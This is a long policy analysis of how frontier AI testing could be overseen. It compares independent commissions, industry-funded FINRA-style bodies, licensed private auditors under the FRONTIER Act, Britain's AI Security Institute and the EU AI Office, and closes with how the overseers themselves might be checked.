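The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that Congress still has, including Senate consent, quorums, supermajority votes and rules of procedure. The Senate could stop a commission from acting by refusing to confirm enough members for a quorum. This gives senators bargaining power, but it can only prevent decisions, and a president who wants no oversight would welcome a commission that cannot act.

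Procedural rules are probably the most useful protection. A president can replace a commissioner in a day, but the new member still has to follow the law on how to change a regulation, which usually means publishing a proposal, answering comments and giving reasons that a court can review. Congress could also require the commission to publish each test result by a fixed date, with any secret details removed, and to record how every member voted. A president would then find it hard to explain dismissing a commissioner the day before publication. Congress already lets the SEC and some other financial regulators send it testimony without White House clearance and could give an AI commission the same right, although *Slaughter* may lead a president to challenge such rules.

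A cap of three members from one party only partly preserves party balance. It prevents a president from appointing five allies but does not force the president to fill the other two seats. In a 2025 dissent, Justice Elena Kagan warned that dismissal at will could end the agencies' "bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Requiring a quorum to include someone from each party would give the president a reason to keep opposition members, but the courts might see this as another unlawful limit on dismissal.

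The staff need protection too, since they run the tests. Gorsuch noted that presidents can move career employees into "policy-making" posts, where the usual safeguards against dismissal do not apply. Congress could specify that evaluators who measure models' capabilities do not hold such posts.

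## Using an industry-funded body or licensed private auditors

A commission would have to pay its experts government salaries, and the president could probably dismiss its members. Some reformers would therefore give much of the work to private organizations under government supervision. One proposal is a single body funded by the whole industry, like the regulator of American stockbrokers. Another is a market of government-licensed private auditors.

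### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit organization that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It is a self-regulatory organization, which means the industry funds it and the SEC, a government agency, supervises it. Most firms that trade securities for the public must join and pay its fees. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Mark Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

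When FINRA wants a new rule, its board sends a draft to the SEC, which normally asks for public comments before deciding whether to approve it. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete parts of them. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its hearing panels can fine a broker or ban one from the industry. A broker who loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

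Congress has used industry-funded bodies to oversee futures trading, the power grid and horse racing. Thomas, who proposed one for AI in April 2026, thinks a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year and that Congress would never let a government agency pay that much. He also expects industry experts to write rules faster than officials, provided the supervisor can write its own rule if they stall.

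FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009, a committee of its board reported that at least five sources had warned FINRA between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford, who was running a $7 billion fraud. FINRA failed to stop him, but so did the SEC, whose staff had suspected him since 1997. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) notes that conservatives have attacked such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state". However, the SEC can take work back. In November, it proposed to take direct control of a market surveillance system run by an organization that FINRA oversees, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

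### The Hassabis plan and the White House version

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

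The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers if the danger became serious enough. Hassabis wanted most board members to be independent and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

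The plan has two weak points compared with FINRA. Brokers have to join FINRA, whereas a developer could ignore the new body during its voluntary phase, and Hassabis did not say who would decide when that phase ends. The body would also set the threshold for its own coverage. Thomas would leave that decision to the government supervisor, because established companies have an interest in where the threshold is set.

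Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The report, carried by Claims Journal, described the plan as an attempt to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies frustrated by June's improvised reviews. Officials had not decided who would pay for the regulator, which tests it would use or what exactly the SEC would do. Thomas points out that the SEC knows how to supervise such a body but lacks the expertise and cleared facilities to judge a test for cyber or biological weapons.

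Hassabis's plan won praise from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, that could block a model from its first day.

The White House plan was reportedly still under consideration in early September. That month Bessent told a House committee that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The president then chose the voluntary accord of 29 September, and Bessent called on the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. The accord kept the plan's industry funding but did not include its supervised body.

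Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind. On 4 December he backed AI principles launched by King Charles, but these are not meant to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). With less than four weeks of the year left, there was no sign of the body he had wanted.

### Objections from the Council on Foreign Relations

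Nguyen and colleagues think a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that its design matters more than its legal form. They worry first about independence, and compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the borrowers who paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A majority of public members on the board may not be enough, because those members can acquire new interests after they join. For example, a retired professor might start advising an investor in AI companies.

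FINRA is also a poor guide to handling secrets. None of its examinations has ever produced information that was a national security asset, whereas an AI test might produce a working method of attack. If the intelligence agencies took charge of such findings, the industry-funded body could become an arm of those agencies without the safeguards that usually apply to them. Without their involvement, though, it might miss dangers that only they know how to look for. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group of cleared intelligence staff should help improve the tests but not write them.

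They doubt that the EU, Britain, South Korea or Japan would accept an American body funded by American companies as a judge of international standards. The American public might not trust it either if it tested for hacking but ignored privacy and jobs. They propose reserving board seats for allied governments and public interest groups. But a board whose members have different aims might struggle to decide quickly about a dangerous model, and some allies would presumably want access to secrets in return for their support.

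A developer could also undermine the body by withdrawing either its funding or access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues propose tying the two together in agreements that last several years. These would help if a company lost interest, but only a law could stop a company that wanted to leave from refusing to renew.

Measurement may be the hardest problem. Models soon reach top scores on a benchmark, which then can't distinguish between them, and testers often don't report how uncertain their results are. A certificate also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. This is sensible, but it would make it much harder to define a simple pass mark like the one Hassabis wants.

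Their main proposal is to separate the money for three jobs:

- **Standards.** No money from AI companies would go into deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Testing tools.** Companies would pay for shared software and equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering group that runs AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluations.** Institutions with a record of public service would test the models. RAND, for example, could contribute its experience of classified research and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

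The separation would keep developers from paying for the standard they have to meet. It costs little, since writing standards is cheap compared with running evaluations. The proposal is less clear on evaluations, because companies would still make the long-term financial commitments.

Thomas would instead charge the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten the budget, and users of foreign and open-weight models on American machines would contribute too. The law would set minimum and maximum rates.

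Any such body would also need protection from competition law, since rivals who agree to delay their products could be breaking it. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. He had Amodei's proposal in mind, but the same suspicion applies to a standards body that can coordinate a slowdown.

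### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The July FRONTIER Act would instead create a market of independent verification organizations (IVOs), private auditors licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Only "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire one. About five companies probably meet that definition.

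An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would prescribe corrections, the subcontractors it wants to use and its staff's qualifications. It would also explain how its methods will keep up with the technology. The under secretary could license the applicant only after finding every part of the plan adequate.

The applicant must also show that it is independent of the AI industry. Auditors would report their sources of funding and check their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest, but the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives leaves later regulations to define a conflict. For a separate yearly audit of whether developers follow their own safety plans, the bill bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and bans payment that depends on the result. It does not expressly apply those two rules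 to IVOs, but Congress could easily add them.

The developer chooses a licensed auditor and must give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer can impose narrow security rules. The auditor examines the company's safety plan, management, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models that only employees use. It must then judge whether each model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a very broad question for a private firm, since an auditor that expects a model to speed up cancer research could accept a higher risk of an epidemic than one that doesn't.

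The auditor must report at least every six months and send the report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a milder version first. Suppose a report dated 1 March recommends stronger protection for a company's model weights. The developer must tell the auditor in writing by 15 March what it will do. If the developer responds on 15 March, the auditor has until 22 March to give a signed opinion on whether the planned action is enough. The developer must send that opinion and a summary of the findings to the under secretary by 31 March, and publish the report with any redactions by the same date. If new information later undermines the auditor's conclusions, the auditor has seven days to send a supplementary report.

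A developer that misses these steps could pay up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no penalty for answering on time but rejecting the advice, although the under secretary's regulations could require some corrections. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary, who can suspend the model.

The under secretary would have to revoke an auditor's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence or it neglected its duties. An auditor would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the developer had ignored the recommendation. That exception gives auditors a good reason to report problems in writing. It might also encourage them to recommend every precaution they can think of, which would make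 the important warnings harder to find.

The threat of losing the licence matters more because the auditor has legal immunity. To overcome that immunity, victims of a disaster would need clear and convincing evidence that the auditor's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. Without the immunity, however, few firms might be willing to audit a frontier model.

Every year the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report on how many licensed auditors there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were from the industry. It would also recommend improvements. It could warn Congress that an auditor had become too close to its client, but it could not revoke the auditor's licence.

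The sponsors prefer private auditors partly because they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) in its defence of the June draft. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped to develop the IVO model, makes a better argument in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). She writes that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, and that a market for auditors would draw money and talent into finding out.

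But paying customers may want a clean report more than better science. There would also be very few customers, and an auditor with two clients could lose half its income by offending one of them. NetChoice, a trade group, raised a different objection, that the audits in the June draft could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

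### What happens when the examined company pays

Credit ratings offer a natural experiment in what happens when companies pay the agencies that rate them. Investors used to pay for ratings of corporate bonds, but Moody's began charging the bonds' issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise came mainly in bonds where S&P had the most incentive to please issuers, because the expected fees were higher or the credit was weaker.

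The consequences were much larger in the market for mortgage securities. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities from 2000 to 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given that rating in 2006. The payment system was one cause. Another was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to study a system that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but the SEC never adopted one.

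The best evidence for such a system comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment they ran with 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, picked at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

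Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had met the standard. Plants also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI audits can also be harder to check than smoke measurements, which an engineer can repeat with the same instrument, because two teams may reasonably disagree about whether a model could help to build a weapon. Still, someone else can repeat many AI tests, and the FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to check an auditor's findings. The larger difference is who chooses the auditor.

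| Arrangement | Who chooses the examiner | Who pays | Who checks the examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Nobody; the law requires membership | Brokers, through fees | SEC, then the courts |
| Hassabis plan | Nobody; one body reviews every frontier model | Mostly the industry | The federal government |
| September accord | Each company | Each company | No official with a stated duty to do so |
| July FRONTIER Act | Each very large developer | That developer | Under secretary |
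| Gujarat experiment | Chance | A central pool | Engineers who repeat measurements |

Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act closer to the Gujarat system without much rewriting. Developers would pay into a fund, and the under secretary would assign each a licensed auditor for a fixed term. Choosing the auditor by lottery might sometimes produce a poor match if there were few to choose from, so the under secretary would need to exclude those without the right expertise. The under secretary could misuse that discretion to favour a company, which is a reason to draw lots among all the qualified auditors and publish the result.

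### Staff who move between laboratories and evaluators

AI companies and their evaluators recruit from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano left OpenAI to start the Alignment Research Center and later joined CAISI. Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. There seems to be no public count of such moves, so it is unclear whether these cases are typical.

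An auditor who used to work at an AI laboratory knows where a company's weak points are likely to be. The greater risk is that auditors will favor companies they hope to work for next. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, the analysts rated their future employers more generously than other agencies did, but they didn't do this for the other companies they rated.

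But the hope of a better job can also make people work harder. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan et al., 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill. They may have behaved differently from the analysts because they were mostly impressing a third party rather than judging their future employer. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for the company under review is in the same position as the analysts.

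American law bars senior bank examiners, for a year after they leave, from working for a bank they recently had lead responsibility for examining. When an analyst joins a company they rated, the rating agency has to review the analyst's recent work. The FRONTIER Act contains neither rule for IVOs. It requires auditors to check their staff for conflicts, and the person who signs a report must certify that the auditor has none, but neither requirement covers a job offer made a month later.

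A waiting period would be harder to apply to AI than to banking. A bank examiner barred from working for one bank for a year can still work for hundreds of others, but someone who has tested models from all five big American developers would be shut out of most of the frontier industry. Many good engineers would refuse the job on those terms. A review of past work would restrict them less, and an employer could also pay its evaluators during the waiting period. Thomas proposes paying the staff of a standards body enough to make it a career, and licensing the safety officers inside companies so that they too have a professional reputation to protect.

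### The constitutional limit on private regulators

Courts have held that Congress may not let a private group regulate others without government control, a principle called the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, the Court upheld a system in which producers proposed prices and a government commission could approve or change them.

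FINRA fits the second pattern when it writes rules, but its power to punish is less secure. It tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have put the expulsion into effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this was probably unconstitutional and that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court let the rest of the case go ahead and did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in 2025.

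That June, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court upheld a fund for telephone and internet service that a private company helps to run. The Court allowed the company to make recommendations and calculate figures because a federal agency kept the power to decide. Lower courts had disagreed about the horse-racing regulator, especially about whether it could investigate and punish before the government steps in. The justices told them to reconsider in light of this ruling.

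These cases would pose little legal risk to a standards body that only tested models from developers who volunteered. But if a failed test kept a model off the market, the body would be doing to a developer roughly what FINRA tried to do to Alpine. A government supervisor would probably have to confirm the result before it took effect, which would sacrifice some of the speed that makes a private body attractive. The supervisor would also need its own experts, or it could do little more than approve what the body sent it. Licensed auditors raise a smaller constitutional problem because they report and recommend, while the commerce secretary decides whether to suspend a model.

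Thomas sees another advantage in a private board because the president, who can now dismiss most commissioners, could not dismiss its members. Whether that holds depends on how Congress sets up the board. In 1995, the Supreme Court decided that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it to serve public aims and the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If Congress created an AI body and let officials appoint most of its board, a court could treat those members as government officers, and the president might then claim the right to remove them. Thomas would avoid this by letting the developers elect the industry's members. The board itself would choose the independent members after the first group, subject to the supervisor's veto. Voters would then have a powerful regulator whose leaders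 no elected official could dismiss.

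## How Britain and the European Union oversee access

Britain and the European Union both kept this work inside government. Britain built a well-funded testing institute that cannot order a developer to do anything. The EU gave a small office the power to demand access to a model and to seek a fine against a company that refuses.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could test models for threats to national security, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no statute protects it. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.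 Howard Lutnick made similar changes to CAISI four months later.

The AI Security Institute reports £66 million a year in funding, several times CAISI's budget, and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. Computing power affects what testers find. In July 2026 the institute warned that low-budget tests can underestimate how well a model hacks, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). For example, a model that fails to break into a network in an hour might succeed if the testers could pay for a full day of computing.

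AISI has no direct regulatory powers and depends on developers to supply their models, which they often do before release. Developers have reason to cooperate because AISI may find weaknesses that their own staff missed, and because Britain is a potential customer. In 2025, Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that included using AI in public services. But a developer that dislikes a result can offer less access next time, and AISI cannot delay a release. Ministers who want these companies to invest in Britain also have a reason not to embarrass them.

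The institute still gets good results. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. The evidence is imperfect because the companies wrote both reports and CAISI may have found flaws it could not make public. But it suggests that a tester without legal powers can be useful if it has enough skilled people and developers give it early access.

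AISI is also close to the intelligence services. In September 2025 the government appointed Adam Beaumont, previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, as AISI's interim director. GCHQ intercepts foreign communications for Britain, much as the NSA does for the United States. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. Through its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, AISI can communicate directly with the prime minister.

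A civilian body therefore leads, and a security agency provides expertise. But GCHQ has the same conflict of interest as the NSA, because both break into foreign networks.

### Who checks the institute

Ministers set AISI's budget and priorities, so they are its most powerful check but also the people best placed to suppress an unwelcome report. Ministers have to answer questions in Parliament. The House of Commons committee that covers science and technology can call ministers and officials to give evidence, and can publish its conclusions.

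The National Audit Office audits the department's accounts and can investigate whether it spends money well. Its head serves a single ten-year term and can be dismissed only after both houses of Parliament vote for it. Auditors have a legal right to see the department's documents, but they may not question the merits of government policy. For example, they could examine whether £66 million a year buys useful tests, but not whether AISI ought to have the power to block a model.

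Secret work is harder to check. A separate committee of Parliament, the Intelligence and Security Committee, oversees GCHQ and meets mostly in private. Its remit centres on the intelligence agencies, so a joint project between GCHQ and AISI could end up with neither committee overseeing it. Journalists can request AISI's documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts information that came from GCHQ and can also protect trade secrets.

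Outsiders therefore learn most from what AISI publishes, such as its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and its research briefings. Other scientists can use these to criticize its methods. But AISI chooses what to publish, and critics cannot repeat a test on a model that only AISI and the model's developer can use.

### The EU AI Office and its powers

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Article 88 of the *EU AI Act* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the law's rules for general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Commission still makes the formal decisions, including those on fines. A developer therefore deals with one regulator instead of 27 national ones.

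The Office would normally start with Article 91, which lets it demand documents and other information. It can then evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company obeys the law, or if it needs to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then request access through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and may appoint independent experts to do the testing. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

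If the Office finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can use Article 93 to require a remedy. In the most extreme case, it can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding, as it does in competition cases. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, thinks such commitments could produce results without years of litigation if the Office uses them early and openly.

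Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher only for companies with more than €500 million in turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph calculates a maximum fine of over €9 billion. The same limits apply to a company that obstructs an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

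In July 2026, the European Commission settled how deep this access can go. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the model's weights, access to the machines that run it, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Access can include everything the developer's own employees have, and can be at any of the levels described earlier, from black-box to white-box, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation.

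The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging of what the testers do, which makes it more important for a watchdog to hold a copy of the Commission's own records.

An outside expert must declare any interests. The Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to the choice of expert. These rules are more specific than the FRONTIER Act's proposed rules for licensed auditors, but they do not bar an expert from joining the developer afterwards.

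### Enforcement since August 2026

The powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026 as scheduled, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A week earlier, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI had come into force. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

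The amendments also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. Yet Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people in July. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

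The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some questions concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others were for companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

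By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 92 to demand access to a model. It prefers to start with informal talks, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "first tool of choice". In September it was still building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In November the Office invited experts to a workshop planned for January 2027 on placing independent evaluators inside companies (the European Commission's *Call for participants*).

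A more basic problem is that the power may come too late. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but it is unclear whether the Commission can then insist on testing it before release.

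The same problem arose with OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, which began in an internal test. Legal experts doubted that the Act applied, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By October the Commission had found no violation and imposed no penalty.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has had more practical access, but has had to negotiate for it. It received Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). It waited only about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. British testers, by contrast, had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for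 weeks before its release in June. The comparison shows how much early access depends on a developer's trust in the tester, though it is not quite fair to the EU, because the Commission's powers began only in August and ENISA does not hold them.

### Who checks the AI Office

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the documents mentioned in those findings, with secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence without redactions, though not the Commission's internal papers. Anthropic had no comparable protections when Lutnick restricted its models.

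In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before any of this happens. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an initial look at the evidence suggests that the developer has broken the law.

The Court of Justice of the European Union can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, as *Recital 169* confirms. It can also raise or lower fines. But a lawsuit does not automatically suspend a decision, so a developer whose model is off the market would have to ask the court for temporary relief. Big cases can be very slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel in 2009, and the courts did not settle the main dispute over that fine until 2024.

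The European Parliament can question commissioners and hold hearings. It can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority, but it cannot dismiss a single commissioner over a bad decision about AI. It also has limited influence over developers. Gouin-Peyrot reported that Anthropic declined to attend a hearing there.

The European Ombudsman, whom the Parliament elects, investigates complaints of poor administration, such as an unjustified refusal to release documents. The Ombudsman can inspect the Commission's files and criticize it publicly, but cannot overturn a decision.

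A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office. The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it but does not force the Office to act. The panel is therefore more useful when the Office has missed a danger than when it has decided to ignore one.

### Comparing the two

| | Britain's AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Voluntary, and common | Legal power disputed |
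| Access after release | Voluntary | Compulsory, with fines for refusal |
| Expertise | More than 100 technical staff | 36 people in the evaluation unit in July, plus outside experts |
| Political control | Technology secretary | The Commission, with one member from each EU country |
| A developer's appeal | Few formal decisions to challenge | Reply to the Commission, then the Court of Justice |

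Britain has more expertise and the EU has more power to compel companies, but effective oversight needs both. AISI could find a serious flaw, and the developer could still release the model. The AI Office could obtain a model's weights but have too few people to study them. Even with enough people, it might not learn why a company considered a risk acceptable or stopped testing when it did. Martino Lena (2026) therefore proposes, in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, that companies disclose such decisions in a standard public form.

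Neither body is independent of politicians. A British minister can redirect AISI by announcement. EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from national governments, but the Commission also handles trade with the United States. After the Commission decided to fine Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with serious consequences (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A commissioner who wants to avoid a trade war has a reason to be lenient with an American developer, regardless of what the testers find.

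Developers have a much better right of appeal in the EU, partly because they have more to appeal against. The judgments of Britain's AISI have no legal force. A company that considers one wrong can argue with the institute, publish its own evidence or withhold its next model from the institute.

### What the United States cannot copy

Most frontier developers are American. They can refuse AISI at little legal risk, but after the June controls they would hesitate to refuse the US government. An American copy of AISI could therefore become a licensing authority even if no one had decided to create one. To keep testing voluntary, Congress would have to prevent officials from punishing companies that declined.

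If the Commission keeps a model off the European market, its developer can still sell it elsewhere and continue its research. An American order could stop the company's work altogether, as the July FRONTIER Act would allow. An appeal that takes years might therefore be tolerable in Europe but could ruin a company in the United States.

The American government can also interfere with both the British and EU arrangements. As written, Lutnick's June order against Anthropic cut off British and European testers. A similar order could stop an American developer from giving its weights to the EU, even if EU law required it. Neither Britain nor the EU has the same power over CAISI.

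AISI also relies on British habits of government. A permanent civil service does most of the work, and the institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in July 2024 without a law to protect it. American presidents replace far more officials, and CAISI lost a director after four days. An American institute would need a statute to be as stable as AISI has been mostly by custom. Passing one is harder in Washington because different parties can control the presidency and Congress, while a British government normally has a majority in the House of Commons.

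The Commission's combination of powers would be even harder to reproduce in the United States. It writes detailed rules, investigates companies and fines them, yet no national leader can dismiss a commissioner. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could almost certainly dismiss the heads of an American agency with those powers.

A court might also strike down the fines. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to a jury trial when the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud. A developer could make a similar argument against an agency that fined it billions of dollars in its own proceedings, so Congress would be safer requiring the agency to seek large penalties in federal court.

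## Checking the overseers

A watchdog that checks an AI overseer can itself be careless or corrupt. It then needs its own watchdog, and so on. The Roman poet Juvenal raised the problem when he asked who would guard the guards whom husbands hired to watch their wives. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) argued that this chain of watchdogs can end.

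### Guards in a circle

His simplest answer needs only three guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2, so every guard is watched.

The circle works only if being watched makes people behave. Hurwicz says enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them. Each guard must therefore be able to see what the next one does, be able to punish misconduct, and have a reason to do both. Hurwicz admits that an honest person may gain nothing by staying honest when everyone else is cheating, so three guards who trust each other could share the treasure among themselves.

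Hurwicz describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. The bribery ended when senior judicial officials set up a sting, which also helped their careers. So guards need not be selfless, but it helps if they are rewarded for exposing other guards. Hurwicz also believed in "intervenors", people with the power and the principles to stop corruption even when they gain nothing by it. Voters can also dismiss elected officials who tolerate corruption.

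All of these conditions are hard to meet in AI oversight. Much of the testing is secret, and voters cannot punish what they never hear about. The circle also fails if one person can dismiss several of the guards at once, as an American president can. The table compares the main American watchdogs.

| Watchdog | What it may see | What it may compel | Who can dismiss it | How secrecy limits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
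| Internal compliance staff | Access logs and test records | Very little | The agency's head | They can see secrets but rarely tell outsiders |
| Inspector general | Nearly all of the agency's records | Documents, including from companies | The president, after notice to Congress | Some secretaries can halt an investigation |
| Government Accountability Office | Most agency records | It can sue an agency for records | Only Congress | Limited access to intelligence work |
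| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Classified records on counterterrorism | Agency records; the attorney general can subpoena others for it | The president | It can publish only unclassified findings |
| Congressional committee | Whatever it can obtain | Documents and testimony | Its chamber, and the voters | Few members and staff see the most sensitive material |
| Court | The evidence in a case | Almost anything the law allows | Congress, by impeachment | The government can withhold state secrets |
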